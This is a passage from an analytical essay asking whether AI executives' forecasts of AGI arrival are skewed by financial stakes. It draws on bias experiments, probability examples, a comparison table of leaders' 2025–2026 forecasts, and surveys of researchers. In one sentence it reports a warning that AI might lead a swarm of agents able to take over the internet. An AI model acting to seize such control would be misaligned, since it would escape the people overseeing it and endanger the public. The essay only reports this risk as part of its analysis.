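*Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) reports an experiment closer to a financial forecast. Participants saw a chart of an asset's past price, predicted a later price, and earned a bonus for accuracy. They also received a payment that didn't depend on their prediction, which rose with the later price for some participants and fell with it for others. Those who gained from a high price had a reason to predict a low one, since the accuracy bonus would then make up for a disappointing price. They nevertheless predicted significantly higher prices than those who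 gained from a low price.

In Mayraz's experiment, paying more for accuracy didn't reduce the bias, but the bias was smaller when the chart left less room for doubt. When AGI will arrive is very uncertain, so this evidence suggests that a stake could greatly distort forecasts of it, even when the forecaster badly wants to be right.

#### How strong is the evidence?

Later experiments often found smaller effects. Stark and Milyavsky gave the motorcycle case to 468 law students, each assigned to act as counsel for one side, and raised all the dollar amounts by half to allow for inflation. Among students who were not prompted to consider the weaknesses of their case, the two sides' predictions of the award differed by $8,172, which was only marginally significant. Their views of a fair settlement differed by $16,351, about twice as much. The prompt eliminated the bias in predictions but not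 in judgements of fairness.

The students' bias was weakest when they made predictions rather than judgments of fairness, and AI leaders are making a prediction when they say when AGI will arrive. The smaller gap may not be due to the prizes for accuracy, although these were larger than in earlier studies. Stark and Milyavsky cite another experiment in which a reward of 100 euros failed to reduce the bias, and Mayraz's result is consistent with that.

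Earlier evidence that people overestimate the chance of events they want was "weak and controversial", according to Seybert (2009) in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, but there was strong evidence that people bet more heavily on those events. In Seybert's experiments, other traders saw the heavy bets, assumed that the bettors had good information, and became too optimistic themselves. Investors who watch a founder commit billions to AGI could make the same mistake.

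All of this makes motivated belief a realistic explanation for early forecasts, but none of it shows how many years a stake would shift a forecast. The effect could be larger or smaller for a founder who has worked on AI for fifteen years than for a law student who has represented a motorcyclist for half an hour. The founder's much greater knowledge could reduce the bias, but he also has far more to lose, which could increase it.

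Spamann also points out that a single prediction can't reveal bias when nobody knows the true answer. The experiments can detect bias because they assigned roles at random, so a consistent difference between the roles must come from the roles themselves. Nobody assigns AI companies to people at random, so a difference between the forecasts of people who run them and people who don't could have other causes.

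### How far to discount a leader's word

An investor often can't tell whether an executive is exaggerating or has convinced himself. She can still work out how much weight to give his forecast by comparing how often he would say "soon" if it were true with how often he would say it if it were false, as in the earlier example of the executive raising money.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI soon, meaning within five years. Out of 1,000 situations like hers, AGI would arrive soon in 300 and not in the other 700. A leader with no stake says "soon" in 90% of the cases where it is true and 20% of the cases where it is false. That gives 270 true statements and 140 false ones. When she hears "soon", the chance that it is true is 270 out of 410, or 66%.

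Now suppose that incentives lead the leader to say "soon" in 60% of the cases where AGI is not coming soon, up from 20%. He still makes 270 correct "soon" statements, but he also makes 420 false ones, so the chance that "soon" is correct falls to 270 out of 690, or 39%. If he says "soon" in all 1,000 cases, she learns nothing from it and her estimate stays at 30%.

| The leader | Says "soon" when true | Says "soon" when false | Her belief after "soon" | Her belief after "not soon" |
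|---|---|---|---|---|
| has no stake | 90% | 20% | 66% | 5% |
| has a stake | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| always says "soon" | 100% | 100% | 30% | he never says it |
| says "soon" more often when it is false | 60% | 80% | 24% | 46% |

A leader's motive to predict that AGI will arrive soon therefore makes the prediction weaker evidence for early arrival, but does not make it evidence for late arrival unless the leader resembles the one in the last row of the table.

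A leader's prediction that AGI will arrive soon could be evidence that it is further away. A company close to AGI might keep quiet to avoid alerting competitors and regulators, while a company whose research had stalled might promise AGI to keep its investors. To use this argument, a critic would need evidence that companies talk more about AGI when their research is going badly.

Agreement among leaders is stronger evidence when they reached their views independently. If five leaders with stakes each said "soon" and had reached that view independently, a listener's belief that AGI will arrive soon would rise from 30% to about 76%. But if all five would have said it anyway for the same financial reason, or if four were repeating the first, the other four forecasts would add little evidence.

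### Selection

Selection can produce a large gap between founders and everyone else without changing anyone's mind.

Example:

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who are equally well informed about AI, the median forecasts for AGI are spread evenly from 5 to 45 years away and average 25. The 100 people with the shortest forecasts, from 5 to 9 years, start companies. Their forecasts average 7 years, while those of the other 900 average 27.

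A survey of AI leaders would find that those with shares expect AGI 20 years sooner than those without. Money attracted the founders to the industry, but they held the same forecasts before they owned any shares.

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to found AI companies. At an annual discount rate of 15%, a payoff of $100 when AGI arrives is worth about $38 today to someone who expects to wait 7 years and about $3 to someone who expects to wait 25. The same shares therefore look roughly twelve times as valuable to the first person.

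Further rounds of selection can follow. If investors back only the half of founders with the shortest forecasts, the funded founders will average 6 years. Journalists may then quote the boldest of them. A founder who comes to expect AGI in 20 years may sell his stake and do something else. His new forecast would then be left out of the founders' average, which would hardly move.

Real sorting is less exact than this, because ambition and rich friends also lead people to start companies. If the 100 founders were a random sample of the half with shorter forecasts, they would average 15 years and everyone else 26. The gap would be about half as large but still easy to see in a survey.

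AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes a similar argument about researchers. A person's forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism and views about the history of technology. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, so experts will tend to be optimistic for reasons unrelated to their expertise. AI Impacts found a gap of roughly two decades between the forecasts of AGI specialists and those of other AI researchers, though it acknowledged that the gap may exist because the specialists know more.

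Selection misleads the public when the selected group makes a disproportionate share of public forecasts. In the example, if founders make half of all public forecasts, the average public forecast will be 17 years, although the average person in the field expects 25. A reader could correct for this by asking people in the field who don't give interviews.

The founders' forecasts may also be wrong, even though no one's stake has influenced them. If everyone is equally informed, the 100 people with the shortest forecasts are no more reliable than the other 900, so the overall average of 25 years is a more sensible estimate than 7 years. This reasoning fails if the founders know something the others don't.

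### Belief that came first

Selection describes a group, while the belief-first explanation concerns one person's history. The two often occur together, but not always. For example, a cheerful man might start companies of every kind, including an AI company, and also happen to expect AGI soon. He would add to the selection effect even though his forecast was not why he founded the AI company.

A forecast recorded before a leader had a stake is good evidence that the stake didn't create it. The record has to date from that time, because a founder's later account of why he started his company is part of how he promotes the company. It can also be unclear when a stake begins. A student who has spent five years training for a career in AI has something to lose if the field disappoints, even if he owns no shares.

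Forming a view before having a stake may also offer some protection against bias. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues used the motorcycle case to test whether it mattered when students learned their role. Some learned it before reading the evidence, while others read the evidence and made their predictions first, then learned their role just before negotiating. The idea behind the test, according to Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), is that people find it easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

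Students who knew their role before reading were less likely to settle. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a substantially smaller difference in the same direction. One of their statistical tests shifted much of the credibility towards no effect, but they still considered the replication successful. In their data, the tendency to give more weight to arguments for one's own side explained the whole effect of knowing the role early.

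A founder who expected AGI soon before he had a financial stake resembles the students who read the evidence first, but only for the evidence available at the time. He has read everything published since then as an owner, so financial bias may have affected his revisions even if it didn't affect his original forecast. If he predicted 2040 when he started and predicts 2029 now, his early record explains why he expected AGI at all, but not why he moved the date up by eleven years.

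### Inside information

A leader who watches an unreleased system do a week's research work in an afternoon has a good reason to predict an earlier arrival of AGI. People with access to unreleased systems often also own shares in the companies building them, so their forecasts could vary with their stakes even if only the access influenced the forecasts.

Inside information should sometimes be disappointing, however.

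Example:

Outsiders think there is a 30% chance of AGI within five years. A company then runs a secret experiment that would justify raising the estimate to 50% if it succeeds and lowering it to 20% if it fails. If the outsiders' 30% was reasonable, the experiment must have a one-in-three chance of success, because a third of 50 plus two-thirds of 20 is 30.

In this example, the company's leaders should be more pessimistic than outsiders two times out of three. If leaders with inside information nearly always give earlier dates than outsiders, either outsiders keep underestimating AI, which is quite possible, or something besides inside information is affecting the leaders' forecasts. Several companies may also have seen the same technical advance at about the same time, in which case their leaders' agreement reflects one piece of good news rather than several.

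Insiders' advantage is temporary, because anyone can test a model once a company releases it. Outsiders' forecasts should then move towards the date that insiders were already giving. If they don't, the insiders probably had a weaker case than they thought. Until the release, outsiders can't check a leader's claim that "if you had seen what I have seen", you would agree, and a leader with nothing to show could say the same.

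### Telling the routes apart

Several routes can affect the same forecast.

Example:

For years, a founder's peers have expected AGI in 2051. In 2020, before he had any stake, he wrote that it would arrive in 2038. He now tells close friends 2034 and journalists 2030.

His forecast was already 13 years earlier than his peers' before he had anything to gain, so his shares can't explain that gap. The four-year difference between what he tells his friends and what he tells journalists looks strategic. The other four-year shift, from 2038 to 2034, is harder to explain because it could come from motivated belief, inside information, or public news that he and his peers interpret differently.

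The table below gives what each route predicts if it acts alone. "Peers" are people of similar expertise without a stake or access to unreleased systems. Some of the tests are weaker than they look:

- An anonymous survey removes the reason to exaggerate only if leaders trust that it is anonymous and don't care about the published average.
- Private messages have audiences too, and a message to a nervous investor or a possible recruit may be as strategic as an interview.
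- People who leave a company often keep their shares. Spamann also cites research in which bias outlasted the role that had caused it, so a former executive who still predicts an early date may still be biased.
- A biased forecast can turn out to be the most accurate one if everyone else expects AGI too late.

| Route | Anonymous surveys | Private messages | Forecasts made before the stake | Forecasts after leaving | Accuracy |
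|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic statements | Gap with peers shrinks or disappears | Later dates than in public | No earlier than peers' | Later, once the leader has sold his shares | Public forecasts less accurate than private ones, unless peers expect AGI too late |
| Motivated belief | Gap remains | Same dates as in public | No earlier than peers' | Later, but perhaps slowly or only in part | Too early, unless peers expect AGI too late |
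| Selection | Gap remains | Same dates as in public | Already earlier than peers' | Unchanged, except among people who left because they had changed their minds | Too early on average, if peers are equally informed and unbiased |
| Belief first | Gap remains | Same dates as in public | Already earlier than peers', and a reason for taking the stake | Unchanged | Depends on the reasons for the original belief |
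| Inside information | Gap remains | Same dates as in public, with references to unreleased results | No earlier than peers' until access begins | Closer to peers' as the information ages or becomes public | Better than peers' |

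## Public predictions compared by stake and over time

If the incentive explanation is right, people with a larger financial stake in AGI should predict that it will arrive earlier. The table below compares twelve people who have spoken publicly about AGI since the start of 2025. They range from founders of AI companies to one of the industry's best-known critics.

Their statements come from these places:

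- Altman spoke to TIME magazine, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026).
- Hassabis spoke to The Wall Street Journal, whose profile of him also appeared as Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.
- Musk was responding to a remark about science by the AI researcher François Chollet, according to Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*.
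- Amodei wrote an essay, "The Adolescence of Technology".
- Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, spoke to the Financial Times.
- Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. So did Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, two of OpenAI's founding researchers.
- Zuckerberg spoke to Meta's investors on an earnings call.
- LeCun spoke to the news agency AFP, as Barfield reported.
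- Marcus wrote in his own newsletter.
- Huang's claim is the one described earlier, that AGI already exists.

| Speaker | When | Forecast | What would arrive | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | 2026 | Already here | An AI agent that can create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars | Founder's shares in Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies |
| Altman | August 2026 | By the end of 2026 | A system he would consider AGI | No direct OpenAI shares, but investments in companies that do business with it |
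| Suleyman | February 2026 | 12 to 18 months (2027) | AI that can fully automate most office tasks | Executive at Microsoft, a large OpenAI shareholder |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Perhaps one to two years (2027–28), perhaps much longer | AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields | Founder's shares in Anthropic |
| Musk | September 2026 | By the end of 2027 or 2028 | AI that outperforms people in every field | Shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI |
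| Hassabis | October 2026 | Two to three years (2028–29) | A system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain | Works for Alphabet and heads a drug-discovery company it backs |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | Five to 20 years (2030–45) | AI that learns as well as a person, then surpasses people | Founder of Safe Superintelligence |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | About ten years (2035) | AI that does any economically valuable task at least as well as a person | Founder of an education start-up at the time |
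| Marcus | July 2026 | Most likely not this decade | Superintelligence | Writes and speaks as a critic of the industry |
| Zuckerberg | July 2025 | "In sight", with no year | AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way | Controlling shareholder of Meta |
| Nadella | February 2025 | No year | For him, the real test is 10% annual growth in the world economy | Microsoft shares |
| LeCun | February 2025 | No year, and not by scaling up language models | Human-level AI | Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, now founder of a rival company |

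Five of the statements date from 2025. AI improved a great deal in 2026, so those speakers may now expect AGI sooner. Hassabis now expects it sooner than he did in 2025. In December of that year, he told Axios that AGI could still be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). That range overlapped with the forecasts Sutskever and Karpathy had given in the previous two months. Much of the gap in the table between Hassabis and the other two therefore comes from comparing his October 2026 forecast with theirs from late 2025.

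### Who gives the early dates

Huang, Altman, Suleyman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis all said that AGI was already here or could arrive before 2030. All six hold senior posts at large companies that build AI or sell the chips for it. The only other people in the table who now hold such posts, Zuckerberg and Nadella, did not give a year. At first sight, this pattern fits the incentive explanation.

The result depends heavily on who counts as exposed. Six people can be chosen from twelve in 924 ways, and in 28 of them all six come from the group of eight at large companies, so chance alone would produce this pattern about 3% of the time. But Sutskever's company plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence, so its value depends on AGI more completely than Microsoft's does. Counting him as exposed raises the figure to 9%. Also counting LeCun, who worked for Meta when he spoke and now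 runs an AI company, raises it to 23%.

Altman is also hard to classify, because he owns no OpenAI shares directly. He gave the earliest future date for AGI. Moving only him to the unexposed group leaves a pattern that chance would match or exceed about 12% of the time.

The twelve people are also not a random sample and did not reach their views independently, as they would have to for these percentages to be valid. They are all famous, partly for their opinions about AI, and a different dozen could include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or Daniel Kokotajlo, who take early AGI seriously but don't run AI companies. Many of the twelve have also worked together. Altman, Musk, Sutskever and Karpathy were at OpenAI when it began, and Amodei joined in 2016. Hassabis and Suleyman co-founded DeepMind. Seven of the twelve forecasts therefore come from people who spent years at one of two organisations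 whose stated aim was to build AGI.

The definitions differ as much as the dates. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test", which Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes: train a system only on what people knew in 1911, and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. (In the version that Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports, the system knows only the science of 1901 and has to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905.)

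Example:

If OpenAI released a system in December 2026 that did most paid office work better than people but failed the Einstein test, Altman might call it AGI while Hassabis might not. Their dates for AGI would then differ by two years or more, even if they agreed about everything the system could do.

### Similar stakes, different dates

In January 2025, Amodei said at Davos that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or by early 2028 at the latest. That December, Hassabis's predicted range began at the end of 2030. So the heads of two leading laboratories, both with access to unreleased models, gave predictions that were about three years apart at the closest.

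Amodei's wealth depended much more on AI than Hassabis's did, which fits the incentive explanation. But by October 2026 Hassabis had moved his forecast to 2028 or 2029, and most of the gap between their forecasts had gone. Exame reports that in August he gave up the daily management of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. His forecast therefore moved earlier as his management role shrank, the reverse of what one would expect if the role were creating the bias. This is only a weak test, because he still works for Alphabet.

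Altman and Greg Brockman allow a cleaner comparison because they work at the same company. Brockman, who has a large stake in OpenAI, expected AGI within a couple of years. Altman, who has no direct shares, said OpenAI would have it by the end of 2026, so direct ownership can't explain his early date. His other investments and his job of raising money for OpenAI could still influence it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, told TIME that the company was about 80% of the way to AGI, but Infobae points out that no scale exists for measuring that.

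In February 2025, Microsoft's Nadella dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Microsoft had a financial reason to want such claims dismissed, because it would have lost its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI reached AGI. An agreement in October 2025 weakened that reason by extending Microsoft's rights to models made after AGI. A year after Nadella's remark, Microsoft's Suleyman predicted that AI would automate most office tasks within 18 months. Both statements fit Microsoft's interests at the time. They are also compatible with each other, since Suleyman was forecasting what AI could do and Nadella was objecting to companies declaring that they had reached AGI, so the change of contract may have influenced neither man.

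The incentive explanation fits Sutskever less well. His company has no product, so investors are paying almost entirely for future superintelligence, yet he said publicly that it might take 20 years. A distant date may still suit him, because it gives him more time before investors expect results. But if incentives can explain both early and late dates, founders' dates can't support the incentive explanation.

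LeCun held this opinion before he had a rival company to promote. When he gave it to AFP in February 2025, he was still chief AI scientist at Meta, so he was criticising his own employer's heavy spending on large language models.

### Shane Legg's forecast from 2009

Legg, DeepMind's third founder, made the best-documented early forecast. In December 2009 he wrote on his blog that AGI was most likely to arrive in 2025, and that the average of all the dates he thought possible was 2028. In a 2011 interview for the website LessWrong, he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster.

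Legg and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for about $650 million, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ντέμης Χασάμπης* (2026). In October 2023, Legg said he still put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. His median forecast stayed the same after he went from having no stake to gaining a share of the DeepMind sale.

Legg, then, didn't form his belief because of DeepMind. By 2009 he had spent years studying machine intelligence, so he had a career to protect, but hardly any money depended on the year he named. At the time, predicting AGI within twenty years was more likely to embarrass a researcher than to make him money.

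We can't tell from Legg's record alone whether financial stakes distort other leaders' predictions. People remember his prediction because it now looks reasonable, while few quote the enthusiasts of the time who named years that have since passed. We also can't tell from his record what he would predict today if he had never sold a company or held shares. After watching fifteen years of progress, he might have moved his forecast to 2026 or to 2035.

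### Amodei since 2007

In 2007 Amodei told a friend that the singularity would arrive by 2040, according to a November 2026 New York Times report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. He didn't take his first job at an AI laboratory, at the Chinese company Baidu, until 2014. The conversation was nearly twenty years old when it was reported, and the singularity is a more extreme event than AGI. Still, he took friends and his sister to conferences on the subject, so his interest began before he became wealthy.

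As with the hypothetical founder discussed earlier, Amodei's early belief helps explain why he went into AI, but not why he later moved his predicted date up by more than a decade.

Before OpenAI began training the language model GPT-3, Dario Amodei and his safety team there feared that it might reach AGI. Their concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by months, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information. Someone who talked about early AGI only to attract investors would not have let that concern delay an investment.

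Critics have paid more attention to Amodei's later predictions. In August 2023 he told Patel that in two or three years a model might seem like a well-educated person to anyone who talked to it for an hour. At Davos in January 2025 he again said two to three years. One participant in an online discussion called this suspicious, since seventeen months had passed and the wait was no shorter. Another replied that the two forecasts were about different things, because an AI can hold an educated conversation without being able to do new scientific research. The reply is fair, but most people who hear "two or three years" twice won't notice that the test has become harder.

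His predicted date did not change between 2025 and 2026. In January 2025 he gave a range of two to three years, and in January 2026 one to two years, both of which mean January 2027 to January 2028. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's valuation rose about sixfold, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026. If his forecast depended closely on the size of his stake, the date should have moved earlier. But his stake may already have been so large in 2025 that further growth made no difference.

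### Altman's changing vocabulary

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He said nobody could tell how far away it was. He therefore took the idea seriously before he had OpenAI to promote, but he didn't predict that it would arrive soon.

OpenAI then used the goal of AGI to recruit. Altman recalled in Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025) that the pitch was "just come build AGI". He said the idea was so heretical at the time that it filtered out 99% of the world, leaving only talented and original thinkers. This selection helps to explain why so many people from OpenAI expect AGI soon. Early forecasts therefore have an audience among potential recruits as well as investors, and a laboratory that can attract researchers with a mission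 may not have to match its rivals' salaries.

His later statements are difficult to line up, because he keeps changing what he is forecasting:

- December 2024: AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think and it will matter much less", as Pulse Nigeria's *Sam Altman's predictions on how the world might change with AI* (2025) quotes him.
- January 2025: OpenAI was "confident" that it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. It might arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, according to a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki.
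- August 2025: AGI was "not a super useful term", he told CNBC just after the launch of GPT-5, because people defined it in different ways.
- February 2026: Early forms of superintelligence might be only a few years away. By the end of 2028, data centres might hold much of the world's intellectual capacity, Евроком's *Сам Алтман* (2026) reported from a summit in Delhi.
- August 2026: OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of the year.

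Altman may drop the word AGI when a model disappoints people and bring it back when he has a new one to sell. GPT-5's launch and the later arrival of the Astra models fit this cynical reading. But his complaint about the word is correct, as the table of definitions shows, and people who dislike a term often keep using it because interviewers ask about it.

His claim that AGI will "matter much less" is surprising from someone seeking investment, because investors would pay less for an AGI that changed little. Amodei has also played down the effects of AGI's arrival, remarking that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Both men predict that AGI will arrive early but have limited immediate effects. This makes their early dates easier to believe, and it could also reassure people who fear the technology.

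In early December 2026, at an Amazon conference, Altman said that by the end of 2027 people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed". Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) contains no date for AGI, although he had promised it for 2026 and less than a month of the year remained.

### Hassabis in 2026

Hassabis changed his forecast more quickly than anyone else in the table. The figures for April and June come from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026):

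- December 2025: five to ten years, or the end of 2030 to the end of 2035.
- April 2026: very likely within five years, or by April 2031.
- June 2026: three to five years, give or take a year.
- October 2026: two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029.

In ten months, the later end of his range moved forward by about six years. The change may not have been this steady, because Free Press Journal notes that other outlets quote longer ranges from two events early in 2026.

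According to Tom's Guide, part of his confidence came from the progress of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks and use other software. Outsiders could see much of that progress too, so he may have been reacting to public news as well as inside information.

He also acknowledged that he had meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Executives rarely admit that they choose their words about AGI for effect. The admission gives readers reason to be careful about treating his public wording as a plain report of his beliefs. It doesn't show that he gave a date he didn't believe, though, and he didn't name shareholders among the people he wanted to persuade.

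### Musk's moving dates

| When he spoke | What he expected | By when | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI that beats people at everything | 2030 to 2040 | 13 to 23 |
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people | 2025 | under 5 |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | 1.7 |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2026 or 2027 | 1 to 2 |
| 31 August 2026 | AI that is superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | 1.3 |
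| September 2026 | AI that outperforms people in every field | End of 2027 or 2028 | 1.3 to 2.3 |

A forecaster who learns nothing new should keep naming roughly the same year, so the wait should shorten as time passes. Legg did this from 2009 onwards. In the 29 months after April 2024, Musk kept moving his predicted date later, by two to three years in total, and he still predicted AGI within one to two years.

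Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, puts the forecasts of April 2024 and August 2026 side by side and argues that Musk quietly moves the date because early dates raise his share prices. Marcus says he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply. (A million dollars is so little to Musk that his silence says almost nothing about his confidence.)

Musk's stake in xAI cannot explain all of his AGI predictions, because his date had already moved from the 2030s to 2025 by July 2020, three years before he founded the company. He did have a stake in AI through Tesla, which was promoting self-driving cars, so the 2020 forecast does not rule out financial bias. Marcus also mentions Musk's overoptimistic promises about driverless cars, which could come from the same financial motive or from a habit of underestimating how long things take. Separating the two explanations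 would require Musk's forecasts about projects in which he has no investment.

### Do predictions cluster around funding rounds?

If executives use early dates to raise money, their dates should be earlier when they are selling shares. Several examples fit this pattern. Musk made a forecast in April 2024, and xAI announced a $6 billion funding round the next month. He made another in January 2026, shortly before SpaceX bought xAI. Amodei published his "one to two years" forecast that same month, and Anthropic announced a $30 billion round on 12 February.

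Other examples don't fit:

- Musk made his forecast of 31 August 2026 eighty days after SpaceX had listed its shares. He was replying to another executive's post about AI agents and hacking, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline* (2026).
- Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis heads, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. He moved to two to three years five months later.
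- In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that he softened this in June 2026, five months before Anthropic listed. Investors might have liked the original better, since a product that replaces so many workers would earn a great deal.

In September 2026 Amodei warned that AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet within six to 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That month he also told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), that AI's pace was a sign "that we need to slow down". A week after the listing he wrote that it might be necessary to limit AI that designs its own successors, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic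 se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain* (2026). His essay calling for slower development appeared 68 days before the listing, so it counts as "near" the share sale if the window is 70 days but not if it is 60.

Lists like these prove little, because AI companies raise money so often. Suppose a company sells shares twice a year, and a forecast counts as near a sale if it falls within 60 days before or after it. The two 121-day windows cover 242 days, or 66% of the year. If an executive makes ten forecasts on random days, there is a more than 25% chance that eight or more will fall near a sale. Anthropic sold shares in February, in the spring and in November of 2026. Three such windows could cover 363 days, so almost any forecast would count as near a sale.

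Predictions can also shift around a funding round for reasons other than financial stakes. Companies often raise money soon after a technical advance, when an honest forecaster would also predict an earlier date. Executives give more interviews when they have something to announce. Before a public listing, predictions could even be biased toward later dates, because US securities rules limit what a company's leaders may say to promote it.

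Marcus gives examples of Musk's dates but doesn't compare them with what Musk says when he isn't selling shares. There appears to be no systematic study of the question. A useful one would need to:

- collect every dated forecast by a fixed list of people, including those who rarely speak and those who own nothing;
- record each definition, and compare only forecasts of the same thing;
- have one team code the forecasts without knowing who made them, and another code the speakers' holdings and the dates of share sales;
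- subtract the forecasts that people without stakes gave in the same month, to remove the effect of public news;
- treat several interviews in one week as a single forecast;
- look for changes in exposure that have nothing to do with progress in AI, such as vesting dates that a contract fixed years earlier.

The comparison would also need many forecasts. Suppose a leader's predicted wait for AGI typically varies by about two years between interviews for reasons unrelated to money, and that selling shares shortens it by six months. Researchers would need about 250 forecasts made near share sales and 250 made at other times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If selling shares shortened the wait by two years, 16 of each would be enough. The public record of a dozen executives might reveal a two-year bias, but probably not a six-month one.

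## Surveys: industry researchers, academics and forecasters

An anonymous survey removes most of the reason to make a strategic statement, because nobody can connect a forecast with the person who gave it. It does not remove the effects of motivated belief or selection.

A single respondent who wanted to influence the published average could hardly do so. In the largest survey discussed here, 1,714 people answered the main question. If one of them gave a date 20 years too early, the average would move about four days earlier.

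These surveys can show whether people in the industry, who tend to have more at stake, expect AGI earlier than academics do. Because they mostly cover researchers and forecasters rather than chief executives, they can't establish whether Altman or Amodei would give a later date in private.

### What researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest survey. In October 2023 they wrote to people who had published the year before in one of six leading AI conferences and journals, offering $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. Of the people they reached, 2,778 (15%) responded.

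They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider when this would be feasible, even if no one adopted it, and to assume no serious disruption to science. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey in 2022, the 50% date was 2060.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier survey, run mainly in the autumn of 2019. The researchers contacted 2,652 authors from two of the same conferences, and 289 gave usable forecasts of human-level AI. Their definition was easier to meet, requiring machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The 50% date was again 2060.

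The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from industry. It also surveys superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. In its June 2026 update, the median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

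That assumption makes the dates earlier than ordinary medians would be. An expert who held both of the panel's median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, which is half of 80%.

| Survey | When | What would arrive | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | AI better than the typical paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | AI better and cheaper than people at every task | 2060 |
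| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | AI better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | AI better and cheaper than people in every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2026 | AI better than a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

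Most of the leaders in the earlier comparison who gave a year named one before 2030. Even the earliest 50% date in this table is 17 years after 2030. The whole difference can't be attributed to money, because the survey dates depend heavily on how the researchers asked the question.

### How wording moves the dates

In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2047 for machines that could do "every task" and 2116 for machines that could do "every occupation." An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers differ by about 70 years. They point out that they told respondents to assume science would continue undisturbed only in the question about tasks. The question about occupations also came after several others about particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, which may have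 made respondents think harder about what would be difficult to automate.

A second change in wording is more relevant to AI leaders. The researchers randomly divided the respondents into two halves. One half gave the number of years until AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing every task. The other half gave the probability that it would do so within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

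Journalists usually ask executives when AGI will arrive, and executives answer with a year or a number of years. This is closer to the first version of the question, so the fairest comparison is with researchers who also named a number of years. Their 50% date was about 2040. If an executive says 2028, the gap is about 12 years instead of 19.

Wording can have even larger effects on other questions about AI. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

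#### The 23% that wasn't a probability

In November 2025, a widely reported result from the Forecasting Research Institute seemed to show that experts rejected the leaders' forecasts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compared predictions by Amodei, Musk and Altman with those of the institute's panel, and reported that the experts gave the leaders' timeline of rapid progress "only a 23% chance of actually happening".

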